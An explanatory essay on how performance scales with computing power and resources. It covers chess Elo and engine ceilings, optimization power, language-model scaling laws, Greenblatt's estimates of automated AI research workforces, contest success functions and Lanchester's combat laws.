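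The chess data run from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer championship. The ratings come from games against people until 2006 and games between computers after that. For protein folding, the team went through about 200 papers and found only five models with usable figures on computing power. The oil estimate covers one company. Before making it, the team removed a downward trend of 14 percentage points a year, which it attributes to the easier wells running out.

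Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement takes exponentially more computing power. For chess and Go, the improvement is linear when measured in Elo. Ten times the computing power brought a gain of 242 points, which multiplies a program's odds against any given opponent by about 4. Measured by those odds, strength rose roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.6. Returns still diminished, but much less than they would if they were logarithmic, in which case each tenfold increase in computing power would add a fixed amount of strength instead of multiplying it.

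The weather result does not depend on Elo, and a degree of error is the same amount at any level. But the data hardly distinguish a logarithmic relation from a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by a fixed percentage. Thompson and colleagues fitted both. In their power law, the error falls by about 8 percent with each tenfold increase. It explains 92 percent of the variation, against 94 percent for the logarithmic line. The two curves are close together over the observed range, in which the error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, but they separate further out. On the logarithmic line, nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero, and a tenth increase would make it negative, which is impossible.

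The team also fitted a power law to the chess ratings, but the fit means little because it uses the logarithm of the Elo rating. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the result, even though the games would be the same.

These estimates are all historical, and software improved along with hardware, so some of the 242 points probably came from better programs. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by arguing that engineers test the effect directly, for example by letting a forecasting model run longer than usual. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, planned its hardware using a similar figure of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

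But computing power is not the only input. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares Deep Blue, which had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that gain would have taken about 120 times as much computing power as Deep Blue had, but Rybka used only a fifth as much.

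### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a measure that applies to any goal, in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. It starts by ranking all the possible outcomes from worst to best by the preferences of whoever is trying to bring one about. The next step is to find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome achieved. Then:

optimization power in bits = log2(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

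A logarithmic scale suits the difficulty of combined tasks, because the chances of doing each at random multiply and their logarithms add. Opening a safe with 10,000 possible combinations takes 13.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000), and opening two such safes takes 26.6. The scale doesn't measure the value of the result, since a safe takes 13.3 bits to open whether it holds ten dollars or a million.

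The measure also doesn't separate skill from other ways of getting results. One commenter objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another pointed out that the formula has no term for the number of attempts. A thief who tries all 10,000 combinations achieves as many bits as one who works out the code from a single clue. Yudkowsky replied to the first objection that he defined intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains, not as raw optimization power. The bits are closer to Dahl's measure of power, which also compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

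That comparison requires a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, assumes a default probability distribution over outcomes, which can describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. The choice of default can greatly change the answer. If the owner left three of the combination's four digits in place, a random turn of the last dial would open the safe one time in ten, and opening it would take only 3.3 bits.

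### What chess shows about other kinds of thinking

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky accepts that chess programs get logarithmic returns in one respect. If each side has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead (counting each player's move separately) means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. A linear increase in depth therefore requires exponentially more computing, and it seems to bring a linear increase in Elo.

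A pessimist could generalise from this to what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains log(w). Reinvesting the gain brings the total to log(w + log(w)), and further rounds add almost nothing. If w is 1,000, the first reinvestment raises the total from 6.908 to 6.915.

Yudkowsky thinks chess is a poor guide to the rest of the world, because other kinds of investment have had different returns. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips grew faster. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If he is right, the returns to science may have been worse than logarithmic. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases and that forecasters should model the causes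 of each curve.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. By his dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each advance in intelligence had required exponentially more evolution, the later step should have taken much longer. But nobody has measured the two steps in a common unit of intelligence, so the second may have been smaller. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and cites brain sizes, preserved tools and signs of language, which he thinks show roughly steady or accelerating progress.

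A second argument does not depend on a scale of intelligence. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, to save energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the benefits of more thinking, measured in surviving offspring, must have kept pace with the energy it used. Yudkowsky admits that this reveals very little about exactly how the benefits grew with more thinking, and that some of the human advantage may come from a one-time gain, the ability to pass on knowledge through language.

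### The scaling paradox

The same question arises for language models, with far more money at stake. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that charts AI companies present as triumphs of scale show severe diminishing returns. When OpenAI released its o1 model, it published a chart of accuracy on a difficult high-school mathematics contest against the amount of computing used. Accuracy rises in a straight line, but the computing axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing by the same factor.

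Ord finds the same problem in the "scaling laws" that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. These relate computing power to test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much computing. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, as Ord proposes, then:

computing power = constant × accuracy^20

Doubling the accuracy takes about a million times (2^20) as much computing. By the estimate Ord uses, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, but he argues that this changes only the constant, not the exponent.

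The exponent of 20 depends on Ord's definition of accuracy. Test loss is already logarithmic, since it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25 percent, and a loss of 3 to about 5 percent. The same million-fold increase in computing therefore doubled accuracy on Ord's scale and multiplied the typical probability by 20, but neither figure measures what the better predictions are worth to a company.

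Ord accepts that AI has improved impressively over time. He writes that although measures of quality scale very poorly with resources, "the real-world impacts may scale much better". If each extra dollar of spending earned more than the last, that would explain why a few companies are each investing as much as they can.

Growth in the time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can do, gives some support to this more hopeful reading. The horizon has recently been growing about tenfold a year, and Ord estimates that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 12-fold a year. If Ord's rate still holds, the horizon is rising almost in proportion to effective compute. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different years, and Lewis's doubt about the value of longer tasks applies here too.

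### When more thinking brings better returns

Logarithmic returns are common in reasoning because so much of it is search. For example, a planner might think of many plans and pick the best. If the quality of the plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the one before, so the returns are slightly worse than logarithmic.

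Having more ideas helps much more if a few ideas are vastly more valuable than the rest. Suppose that one idea in 100 is at least 10 times as valuable as an ordinary one, one in 10,000 is at least 100 times as valuable, and so on. Having 100 times as many ideas then makes the best of them about 10 times as valuable, however many the thinker started with. But the thinker has to recognise the best idea without testing them all, and unusual ideas may be the hardest to judge.

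Skill can also make the search smaller. A chess program that can safely ignore all but three of ten possible moves at each turn can look 12 moves ahead with about half the computation needed to look 6 ahead using all ten. Search depth still grows logarithmically with computation, but each tenfold increase adds about twice as much depth.

Splitting a problem into parts can help even more. Suppose a proof has 12 steps with ten options at each, which makes a trillion possible sequences. A mathematician who can guess the right halfway result needs to search only two sets of a million sequences. As long as mathematicians can keep finding useful intermediate results, the amount of searching grows in proportion to the proof's length instead of exponentially.

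Logarithmic gains in skill can also bring large gains in results when success is rare, as it is on problems at the edge of a system's ability. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each of 10,000 open problems, so it would solve 10 on average. An improvement equivalent to 242 Elo points would multiply its odds by 4 and raise that average to about 40. The same improvement would do little for a system that already solved 99 percent of the problems.

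### Choosing a scale by the payoff

The best scale for a skill depends on how the skill produces benefits. A logarithmic scale is suitable when the benefit depends on the ratio between one side's strength and another's, and a linear scale is suitable when every unit of performance adds the same benefit. When the benefit depends on crossing a threshold, neither scale works well, and what matters most is whether the performer has crossed it.

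A championship between two chess programs depends on the ratio of their strengths. If both gain 200 rating points, neither becomes more likely to win. Some contests outside chess also depend on the ratio, but others depend more on the difference between the two sides. Logarithms are useful in forecasting for a related reason, since a bettor who reinvests the winnings multiplies their wealth with each bet.

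Drilling for oil is closer to the linear case. If wells are of similar value, one more percentage point of success means one more productive well in every hundred, whether the rate rises from 30 to 31 percent or from 69 to 70. The computing needed to raise the rate can still grow exponentially, as it did for BP, whose success rate rose by 43 points with each tenfold increase in computing. But Thompson and colleagues put the average cost of an offshore well at $650 million, so avoiding even a few dry wells could pay for a very large computer.

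In Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, the value of extra skill depended on a threshold, because IBM wanted to beat the world champion. A machine 200 Elo points weaker would probably have lost, while one 200 points stronger would have won more easily but earned IBM little more publicity. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the leading chess computers peaked around the Kasparov matches and then fell, even though the programs kept improving.

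## How much room there is above human performance

The Elo scale has no maximum, but performance at a task often has a limit. No amount of computing power will let a program win at tic-tac-toe against someone who plays correctly. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance at a task. When headroom is small, a machine can outscore everyone and still do little that the best people couldn't.

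### Where headroom is small and where it is large

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sorts tasks by how much room for improvement they seem to have. At some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe and reliably solving Rubik's cubes, people know what the best performance looks like and already get close to it. Some products are also nearly as good as they can be. If forks have reached 95 percent of their possible value, as Grace suggests, a perfect fork would be worth only about 5 percent more than an ordinary one, whoever designed it.

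Other tasks leave little room above human performance because they quickly become intractable. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work of solving it, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Grace puts long-range weather forecasting in this group.

Grace expects more headroom where people use inefficient methods. A person can hold only a few digits in mind at once, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would do arithmetic much faster. Headroom is also large where thinking takes most of the time and doing the task twice as fast is twice as good. But often something else takes most of the time. If a new drug needs one year of thinking and nine years of trials, instant thinking would shorten the project only from ten years to nine.

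Contests are harder to classify. A lawyer always gains from being better than the opposing lawyer, so a machine has plenty of room to beat people in court. But if both sides use equally good machines, neither wins more cases than before.

Grace guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of room above human performance, though she calls the question open. She mentions that someone might be able to calculate the best possible performance in chess, and several people have tried.

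### How far chess engines are from perfect play

Ed Felten worked out a limit in Princeton CITP's 2018 post on measuring AI performance. Suppose a player makes no mistakes in half of all games and at least one mistake in the other half, where a mistake is a move that leads to a worse result against perfect play. In the flawless games the player does as well as a perfect opponent, so over many games the two share those points equally. Even if the player loses all the other games, the total score is at least 25 percent. That puts the perfect player's odds at no more than 3 to 1, so:

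largest possible gap = 400 × log10(0.75 / 0.25) = 191 Elo points

Felten rounds this to 200. The same reasoning gives a limit for any share of flawless games:

| Share of games without a mistake | Lowest possible score against perfect play | Largest possible gap to perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 35 points |
| 50% | 25% | 191 points |
| 10% | 5% | 512 points |
| 1% | 0.5% | 920 points |

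To use the table, we need to know how often an engine plays a flawless game. Felten relied on research by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, which suggested that perfect play would be rated about 3,600. Stockfish was then rated around 3,400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps 3,500. The best programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so Felten expected their ratings to level off within a few years.

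Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) explains the estimate. Regan assumed that a slightly randomised version of the best programs could score at least 10 to 15 percent against any strategy. Stockfish was rated 3,226 on the Top Chess Engine Championship scale. A score of 10 to 15 percent corresponds to a gap of about 300 to 380 points, which puts the ceiling between roughly 3,530 and 3,610. Regan also plotted players' ratings against the average size of their errors and extended the line to zero error.

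Peter Gerdes, one of Regan's readers, objected in the comments that an engine's error rate depends on its opponent. A perfect player who knew exactly how Stockfish worked could simulate it and steer each game towards a position that Stockfish would misplay. The randomised Stockfish is harder to trap this way because it sometimes chooses at random between equally good moves. Regan's assumption is still a guess, but somebody could refute it by building a program that scores more than 90 percent against the randomised Stockfish.

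Regan has since widened the range for perfect play to between 3,500 and 4,000, in seminar notes on chess titled *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025). He thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17 could score 25 percent against any opponent, in which case no player could have a rating above the 3,800s. Extending the error line has been less reliable. Data from late 2024 on average errors put perfect play at 3,193, below the engines' own ratings, while data on how often players choose the engine's top move put it above 5,000. Regan warns against trusting either figure, because the engine settings used to judge the moves play at only about 3,100 to 3,200.

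### Ratings and draws since 2018

Engine ratings have passed 3,600 and are still rising, with Stockfish now at about 3,650 on the main CCRL list. This doesn't necessarily mean Felten's forecast was wrong, because each list has its own scale and Regan's ceiling of 3,600 is on the championship's. In 2017 the top engines were rated about 3,200 on the championship's list and above 3,400 on CCRL's, so an engine at 3,650 on CCRL's list might still be below Regan's ceiling.

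Draw rates are better evidence because they don't depend on a rating scale. When Wilhelm Steinitz won the first world championship in 1886, 25 percent of the games were drawn. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, more than 75 percent of the slow games were drawn, according to The Spectator (2022). The Stockfish developers report a draw rate approaching 100 percent between top engines of similar strength, at least from balanced openings and with enough time to think. The testing site SCCT (2025) recorded 93 percent draws in a November 2025 engine tournament with 15 minutes per side plus 3 seconds per move.

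Draws are even more common in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and take days over a move. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share at around 98 percent in many tournaments. Jon Edwards won the 32nd correspondence world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

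So many draws make progress hard to see in the ratings. If 98 percent of games are draws and the better engine wins all the rest, it scores 51 percent, which is a lead of 7 Elo points. Testers therefore start games from positions in which one side already has an advantage. The organisers of the TCEC engine championship do this in their top leagues because the draw rate would otherwise "soar to unacceptable levels". The Stockfish developers note that such openings also increase the Elo differences between engines. The Stockfish project reports a gain of up to 44 points for version 19, but this is hard to interpret without knowing the starting positions.

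Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. If so, near-perfect players should draw nearly all their games, and the engines do. Friedel (2026) argues on this basis in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no player will ever exceed about 4,000. The argument supports a ceiling but not that particular number. Around 2010, one of Friedel's readers estimated a ceiling of about 3,800 by projecting how draw rates rise with ratings and thinking time. That reader now leans towards 3,700.

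Two engines can also draw because neither notices the other's mistakes. In 2017, Stockfish was already drawing most of its games against its rivals, but AlphaZero, which used a different method, beat it with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics complained that the match settings weakened Stockfish. In endgames, researchers have tabulated perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. Regan points out that without the tables, no program would find many of these moves. Chess as a whole may therefore leave plenty of room for improvement, even if the usual starting position gives players few chances to use it.

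Regan's range of 3,500 to 4,000 puts perfect play about 600 to 1,100 points above Carlsen's peak rating, so a perfect player would be a favourite over Carlsen at odds of between 35 to 1 and 620 to 1. Machines have already surpassed humans by more than this in other games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, reached a rating more than 1,500 points above the best humans, which means odds of more than 5,000 to 1, and AlphaZero did about as well in shogi, the Japanese form of chess. Regan attributes the difference to draws, which are common in chess. A weaker chess player can often get a draw, which limits how far the stronger player's rating can rise above theirs.

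### Predicting chaotic systems

Weather has a different kind of ceiling. In a chaotic system, small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every 1.5 days. If the initial error is e and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E, then:

useful days = 1.5 × log2(E / e)

When the error in a forecast doubles every 1.5 days, making the measurements ten times as accurate extends the forecast by 1.5 × log2(10), or about 5 days. The next tenfold improvement adds only another 5 days. Forecasting a month further ahead would require measurements about a million times as accurate, because the error doubles 20 times in a month.

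Assuming a steady doubling time is optimistic, because small disturbances in the real atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Each improvement in measurement can therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before.

A more intelligent weather forecaster can get more information from the same instruments and make fewer errors in modelling the physics, but can't recover details that nobody measured. If human forecasters already achieve most of the accuracy the instruments allow, a much more intelligent system would extend the range of useful forecasts by a few days at best.

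The limit applies to detailed predictions. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. People can also steer systems they can't predict. A pilot doesn't need to know what gusts the plane will meet in an hour, because the pilot can correct the course as they come. A limit on prediction therefore constrains power less than it first appears to, especially for someone who can react quickly.

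### Greenblatt's yardsticks: rank and standard deviations

Elo points can't be compared with days of warning. A common measure would have to describe skill in terms that apply to any profession. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried two such measures in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025). He wanted to know how good AI systems would become if they took over all of an AI company's research. His median guess was that this would multiply the company's effective compute a million-fold within a year.

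A company can spend a gain in effective compute on running more copies of a system, on running each copy faster or on making each copy more skilled. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold gain could bring 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and one of two improvements in quality:

- In the rank-order model, the system's rank among human professionals improves 20-fold. Going from 1,000th best in a field to 50th best would be one such improvement. Nobody can rank above first, so past that point Greenblatt imagines extra Earths. A system ten times better in rank than the best human is as good as the best person from ten Earths.
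- In the standard-deviation model, the system gains 1.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's skill varies, and Greenblatt assumes that skill in a profession follows a bell curve.

The threefold increase in copies is plausible if the gain comes from better algorithms. A model trained with ten times the compute needs only about three times as much compute to run. If better algorithms make the hardware ten times as productive, the same hardware can run about three times as many copies of the better model.

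Greenblatt based the 1.2 mainly on comparisons between OpenAI's models. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and its exam scores were higher by 0.5 standard deviations (on the SAT, a US college admissions test) to 1.9 (on a calculus exam). Three later models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each did about one standard deviation better than the last in programming and mathematics contests, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

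Other evidence suggested faster gains. During training, a version of AlphaGo Zero improved from about the level of the 1,000th best human to slightly better than the best while its compute grew less than threefold, which would mean around 4 standard deviations for a tenfold increase. Greenblatt also considered human brains, where one standard deviation above average size means about 12 percent more volume and goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Twenty such steps would make a brain roughly ten times as large and add 6 standard deviations of IQ. He gave this estimate less weight, partly because larger brains may go with good health and good genes that raise IQ in other ways. The estimates run from about 1 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and Greenblatt says his own figure has "huge error bars".

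### Six tenfold steps

Greenblatt starts with 20,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person, so together they do the work of a million researchers. The factor of 50 includes faster thinking, working around the clock and better coordination. Each copy is about as good as the 10th best human at AI research, or the 100th best in similar professions. The table shows six tenfold gains for one of those similar professions, which has 2 million people.

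| Tenfold gains | Copies | Speed | Equivalent human workers | Quality by rank | Quality in standard deviations above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 50 times | 1 million | 100th best human | 4.0 |
| 1 | 60,000 | 63 times | 3.8 million | 5th best human | 5.2 |
| 2 | 180,000 | 78 times | 14 million | best of 4 Earths | 6.4 |
| 3 | 540,000 | 98 times | 53 million | best of 80 Earths | 7.6 |
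| 4 | 1.6 million | 122 times | 198 million | best of 1,600 Earths | 8.8 |
| 5 | 4.9 million | 153 times | 742 million | best of 32,000 Earths | 10.0 |
| 6 | 14.6 million | 191 times | 2.8 billion | best of 640,000 Earths | 11.2 |

Greenblatt, rounding up, arrives at 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers. By rank, they are a million times better than the best human. In the other model, they are about 6 standard deviations above the best human, who is about 5 above the median. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that such a workforce could, within a year, bring technological progress as transformative as extreme versions of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom).

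Standard deviations and rank agree fairly well as measures of quality among good professionals but diverge above that level, because each further standard deviation improves rank by a larger factor. In a field of 2 million people, moving from the median to one standard deviation above it improves a person's rank about threefold. Moving from 3 to 4 standard deviations improves it more than 40-fold, from about 2,700th to 63rd, and moving from 5 to 6 improves it almost 300-fold. A gain of 1.2 standard deviations improves rank about 20-fold for someone in the top 7 percent and more than 300-fold for someone already 4 standard deviations above the median.

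The best person from a million Earths would be about 7 standard deviations above the median, only 2 above the best human on this one. Finding someone 6 above the best human, or 11 above the median, would take more than a billion trillion Earths if the bell curve held that far. Greenblatt doubts that it does. He thinks human variation probably stops at around 7 to 9 standard deviations, in which case no number of Earths would be enough.

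Greenblatt expects the rank-order model to be more accurate near the top of the human range and to underestimate how fast skill improves beyond it. In Go, for example, he thinks the best program people could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. That program might be 3 to 8 tenfold increases in effective compute ahead of the first program to beat the best human. Under the rank-order model, three increases would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths, but seven would surpass the best from a billion. The example is therefore strong evidence against the model only if the program's lead is fairly small.

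As a rough check, Greenblatt also estimated progress from time. If AI systems take two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, a gap of about 3 standard deviations, then five years' worth of progress would cover 7.5 standard deviations. This is close to the 7.2 from six steps of 1.2, but the agreement depends on the assumed two years, as three years would give a result of 5.

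### Whether a standard deviation means the same everywhere

A standard deviation measures how unusual a performer is among people. It doesn't show how much better the performer's results are, and the relation between rarity and results varies by field.

Suppose radiologists read 90 percent of a set of scans correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A perfect reader would be 5 standard deviations above the average, about where Greenblatt puts the best person in a field of 2 million. No reader could be 6 standard deviations above that, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. The highest achievable accuracy may be even lower, since some sick patients' scans don't show the disease.

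Go has room for much larger gains. By Greenblatt's figures, the step from the 1,000th best player to slightly above the best human was 1,600 Elo points and about 1.9 standard deviations, or around 840 points per standard deviation. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's lead of more than 1,500 points over the best humans was about 2 standard deviations, which was enough to win almost every game. A lead of six standard deviations would be about 5,000 points. Nobody knows whether a lead that large is possible in Go, but it would hardly change the results against humans, who already lose almost every game at 2.

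Research matters most for Greenblatt's calculation and is the hardest case to measure. The best scientist at an AI company seems to get far more out of the same computing power than the median one, so Greenblatt doesn't expect the benefits of skill to stop at the human maximum. But 6 standard deviations beyond the best human is a larger gap than the one between the median and the best. Steep diminishing returns could begin just above the level of the best human, where the evidence ends.

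The size of a standard deviation also depends on the group of people being measured. Greenblatt took some of his standard deviations from exams such as the SAT, whose scores reflect everyone who takes them, and applied them to professions. Physicists vary much less in school mathematics than college applicants do, so one standard deviation on the exam could equal several among physicists. He acknowledges the mismatch but thinks it matters less than the other sources of error.

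Greenblatt points out that low headroom in one field need not limit an AI system much, because the system may be able to reach its objective another way. For example, a company that can't improve its weather forecasts can still reduce storm damage by building stronger roofs.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

"Superhuman" usually means better than the best human, by any margin. That margin can't be large where the best human is already close to the best possible performance. A perfect tic-tac-toe program isn't superhuman by this definition, since a careful child never loses either. A machine can solve a Rubik's cube far faster than any person but hardly more reliably, so whether it is superhuman depends on whether one cares about speed or reliability.

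CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its test. Suppose a later program beats every radiologist, misreading 1 scan in 100 where the best of them misreads 2. Its practical value to a hospital depends on who would otherwise read the scans. A hospital that already employs the best radiologist would halve its errors, but that is a gain of one correct reading per 100 scans. A hospital with an average radiologist, or with none, would gain much more.

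The room above human performance also depends on which tools the human may use. Stockfish is far stronger than Magnus Carlsen playing without a computer. But against a strong correspondence player with last year's engine and several days for each move, the newest version of Stockfish would probably draw almost every game.

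## How skill and resources combine to decide a contest

Elo ratings predict results between players who start with the same pieces and usually the same time on the clock. Outside games, the two sides seldom start with equal resources, and a less skilled competitor can win by committing more money, people or computing power. Economists study this trade-off with contest success functions, formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, from what each side commits. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* (2012) that the same few formulas apply to wars, lawsuits, lobbying, advertising, patent races and election campaigns.

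### The ratio form and the difference form

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of formula. Let C1 and C2 be the resources that the two sides commit, and p1 and p2 their chances of winning. In the ratio form:

p1 / p2 = (C1 / C2)^m

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. If m is 1, a side with twice the resources is a 2 to 1 favourite. If m is 3, it is an 8 to 1 favourite, and if m is close to 0, the contest is nearly a coin toss whatever the sides commit. In the difference form, what matters is how many more units one side commits:

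p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 − C1)))

Here k has the same role as m. An example adapted from Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009) shows how much the two forms differ. Suppose two fighters have a 67 percent chance of beating one. In the ratio form, 2,000 fighters also have a 67 percent chance of beating 1,000. In the difference form, one extra fighter gives the same advantage whatever the size of the armies, so 1,001 fighters have a 67 percent chance of beating 1,000, and 2,000 are practically certain to win.

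The forms also differ in what happens to a side that doesn't fight. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its opponent commits anything. This makes peace unstable, because if neither side had an army, either could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent by hiring a single soldier. In the difference form, one soldier changes little, so both sides may prefer to save the expense. A weak side may also prefer to submit. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66, and the second does best by committing nothing and still keeps 6.7 percent of the prize.

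Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He preferred the difference form where the loser has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. He also thought armies gain most from reinforcements when the two sides are about equal. The difference form always has this property, but the ratio form with m = 1 does not, because each additional soldier adds less than the one before from the start.

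The Elo system fits the difference form when written with ratings, with k at about 0.0058, and the ratio form when written with strengths, with m at 1. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (Mehmet Mars Seven, 2026) notes that economists use the version with strengths for lobbying. Taking logarithms of the resources always turns the ratio form into the difference form, so either form can be used for chess. For armies and budgets, which form is right is a question of fact, because people can count soldiers and dollars without knowing who won.

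### What a skill advantage is worth in resources

Hirshleifer's formulas treat the two sides as equally skilled, but he pointed out that one could multiply each side's resources by an effectiveness coefficient. The ratio form then becomes:

p1 / p2 = (a1 × C1 / (a2 × C2))^m

The coefficients a1 and a2 measure how much each side gets out of a unit of resources. A side that is ten times as effective is evenly matched with an opponent that has ten times the resources, whatever the value of m.

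Unfortunately, nobody observes effectiveness directly. What people usually know is how often one side wins when resources are equal, as when two chess engines run on the same hardware. The resources then drop out of the formula, and the odds are (a1/a2)^m. To find the resource deficit that would exactly cancel the advantage, we undo the exponent:

cancelling deficit = (odds at equal resources)^(1/m)

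A tenfold deficit in resources cancels a 400-point Elo advantage if m is 1, but a 2.15-fold deficit is enough if m is 3.

| Advantage at equal resources | Odds | Cancelling deficit if m = 0.5 | If m = 1 | If m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Elo points | 1.8 to 1 | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 400 Elo points | 10 to 1 | 100-fold | 10-fold | 2.15-fold |
| 800 Elo points | 100 to 1 | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 4.6-fold |

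In a more decisive contest, a given win rate makes up for a smaller shortfall in resources, because even a small advantage wins nearly every time. A competitor who wins 99 percent of contests with equal resources may be a hundred times as effective as the opponent or less than five times as effective. In the second case, an opponent with five times the resources would be the favourite. One therefore needs both the win rate and m, the decisiveness of the contest, to work out how many resources a skill can replace. Estimating m takes results from contests in which the resources were unequal.

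Such a formula can be derived from a model of research competition. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe (2003) in which firms run experiments and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. If one laboratory runs 300 experiments and another runs 100 of the same quality, each of the 400 experiments is equally likely to produce the best idea, so the first laboratory has a 75 percent chance of winning. This is the ratio form with m equal to 1. If the smaller laboratory's researchers are so good that each of their experiments is worth the best of three at the larger one, the two laboratories have equal chances, because the threefold advantage in skill makes up for running 200 fewer experiments.

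Not every advantage multiplies resources. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives each contestant a weight of b + a × C^r, where r is the decisiveness and b is a head start that the contestant has without committing anything. A well-known politician might start with the equivalent of 100 units of advertising. Against an unknown rival who buys 100 units, the politician has an even chance without spending anything (with a and r at 1). If both buy 1,000 units, the head start raises the politician's chance only to 52 percent. An advantage that multiplies resources keeps its value as spending grows, while a head start fades. (In Yu's formula, as in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), a stands outside the exponent, so the ratio of two contestants' a's is already the odds at equal resources when neither has a head start.)

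Luck can limit how often even the most skilled player wins. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) models games as if a coin toss decided some share of the results and skill decided the rest. If the coin toss decides 20 percent, even a perfect player loses one game in ten. That record would correspond to an Elo advantage of about 380 points, no matter how much weaker the opponent was.

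### Lanchester's laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published an older model of numbers and skill during the First World War. In *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005), a mathematician's introduction to the subject, two armies called red and green destroy each other's units until one side has none left. If every unit can aim at any enemy, each army loses units at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers times the enemy's effectiveness per unit. It follows that:

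fighting strength = effectiveness × numbers²

Under the square law, the army with the greater fighting strength wins. That strength grows with the square of the army's numbers because a larger army fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through.

Under the linear law, fighting strength is effectiveness times numbers, not numbers squared. Lanchester applied it to ancient hand-to-hand combat, where soldiers at the back can't fight until someone in front of them falls. It also describes artillery fired blindly into an area, because shells hit more units when the area contains more of them. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also applies the square law to direct fire and linear laws to ancient combat and indirect fire.

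A side outnumbered three to one needs three times the effectiveness per unit to break even under the linear law, and nine times under the square law. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that, by the same arithmetic, it takes relatively few extra soldiers to offset poor skill in a square-law battle. An army whose soldiers are half as effective as the enemy's breaks even with 41 percent more soldiers than the enemy under the square law, but needs twice as many under the linear law.

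Which law applies depends partly on tactics, and a skilled side can choose tactics that suit it. In MacKay's example, the reds have twice as many units, say 200 against 100, and the greens are three times as effective. The reds win one big battle, because 200² is more than 3 × 100². But if the greens can split the reds into two groups of 100 and fight them one after the other, about 82 greens survive the first fight and 58 survive the second. Splitting the reds lets the greens win without becoming more effective, because it prevents the reds from using their numbers all at once.

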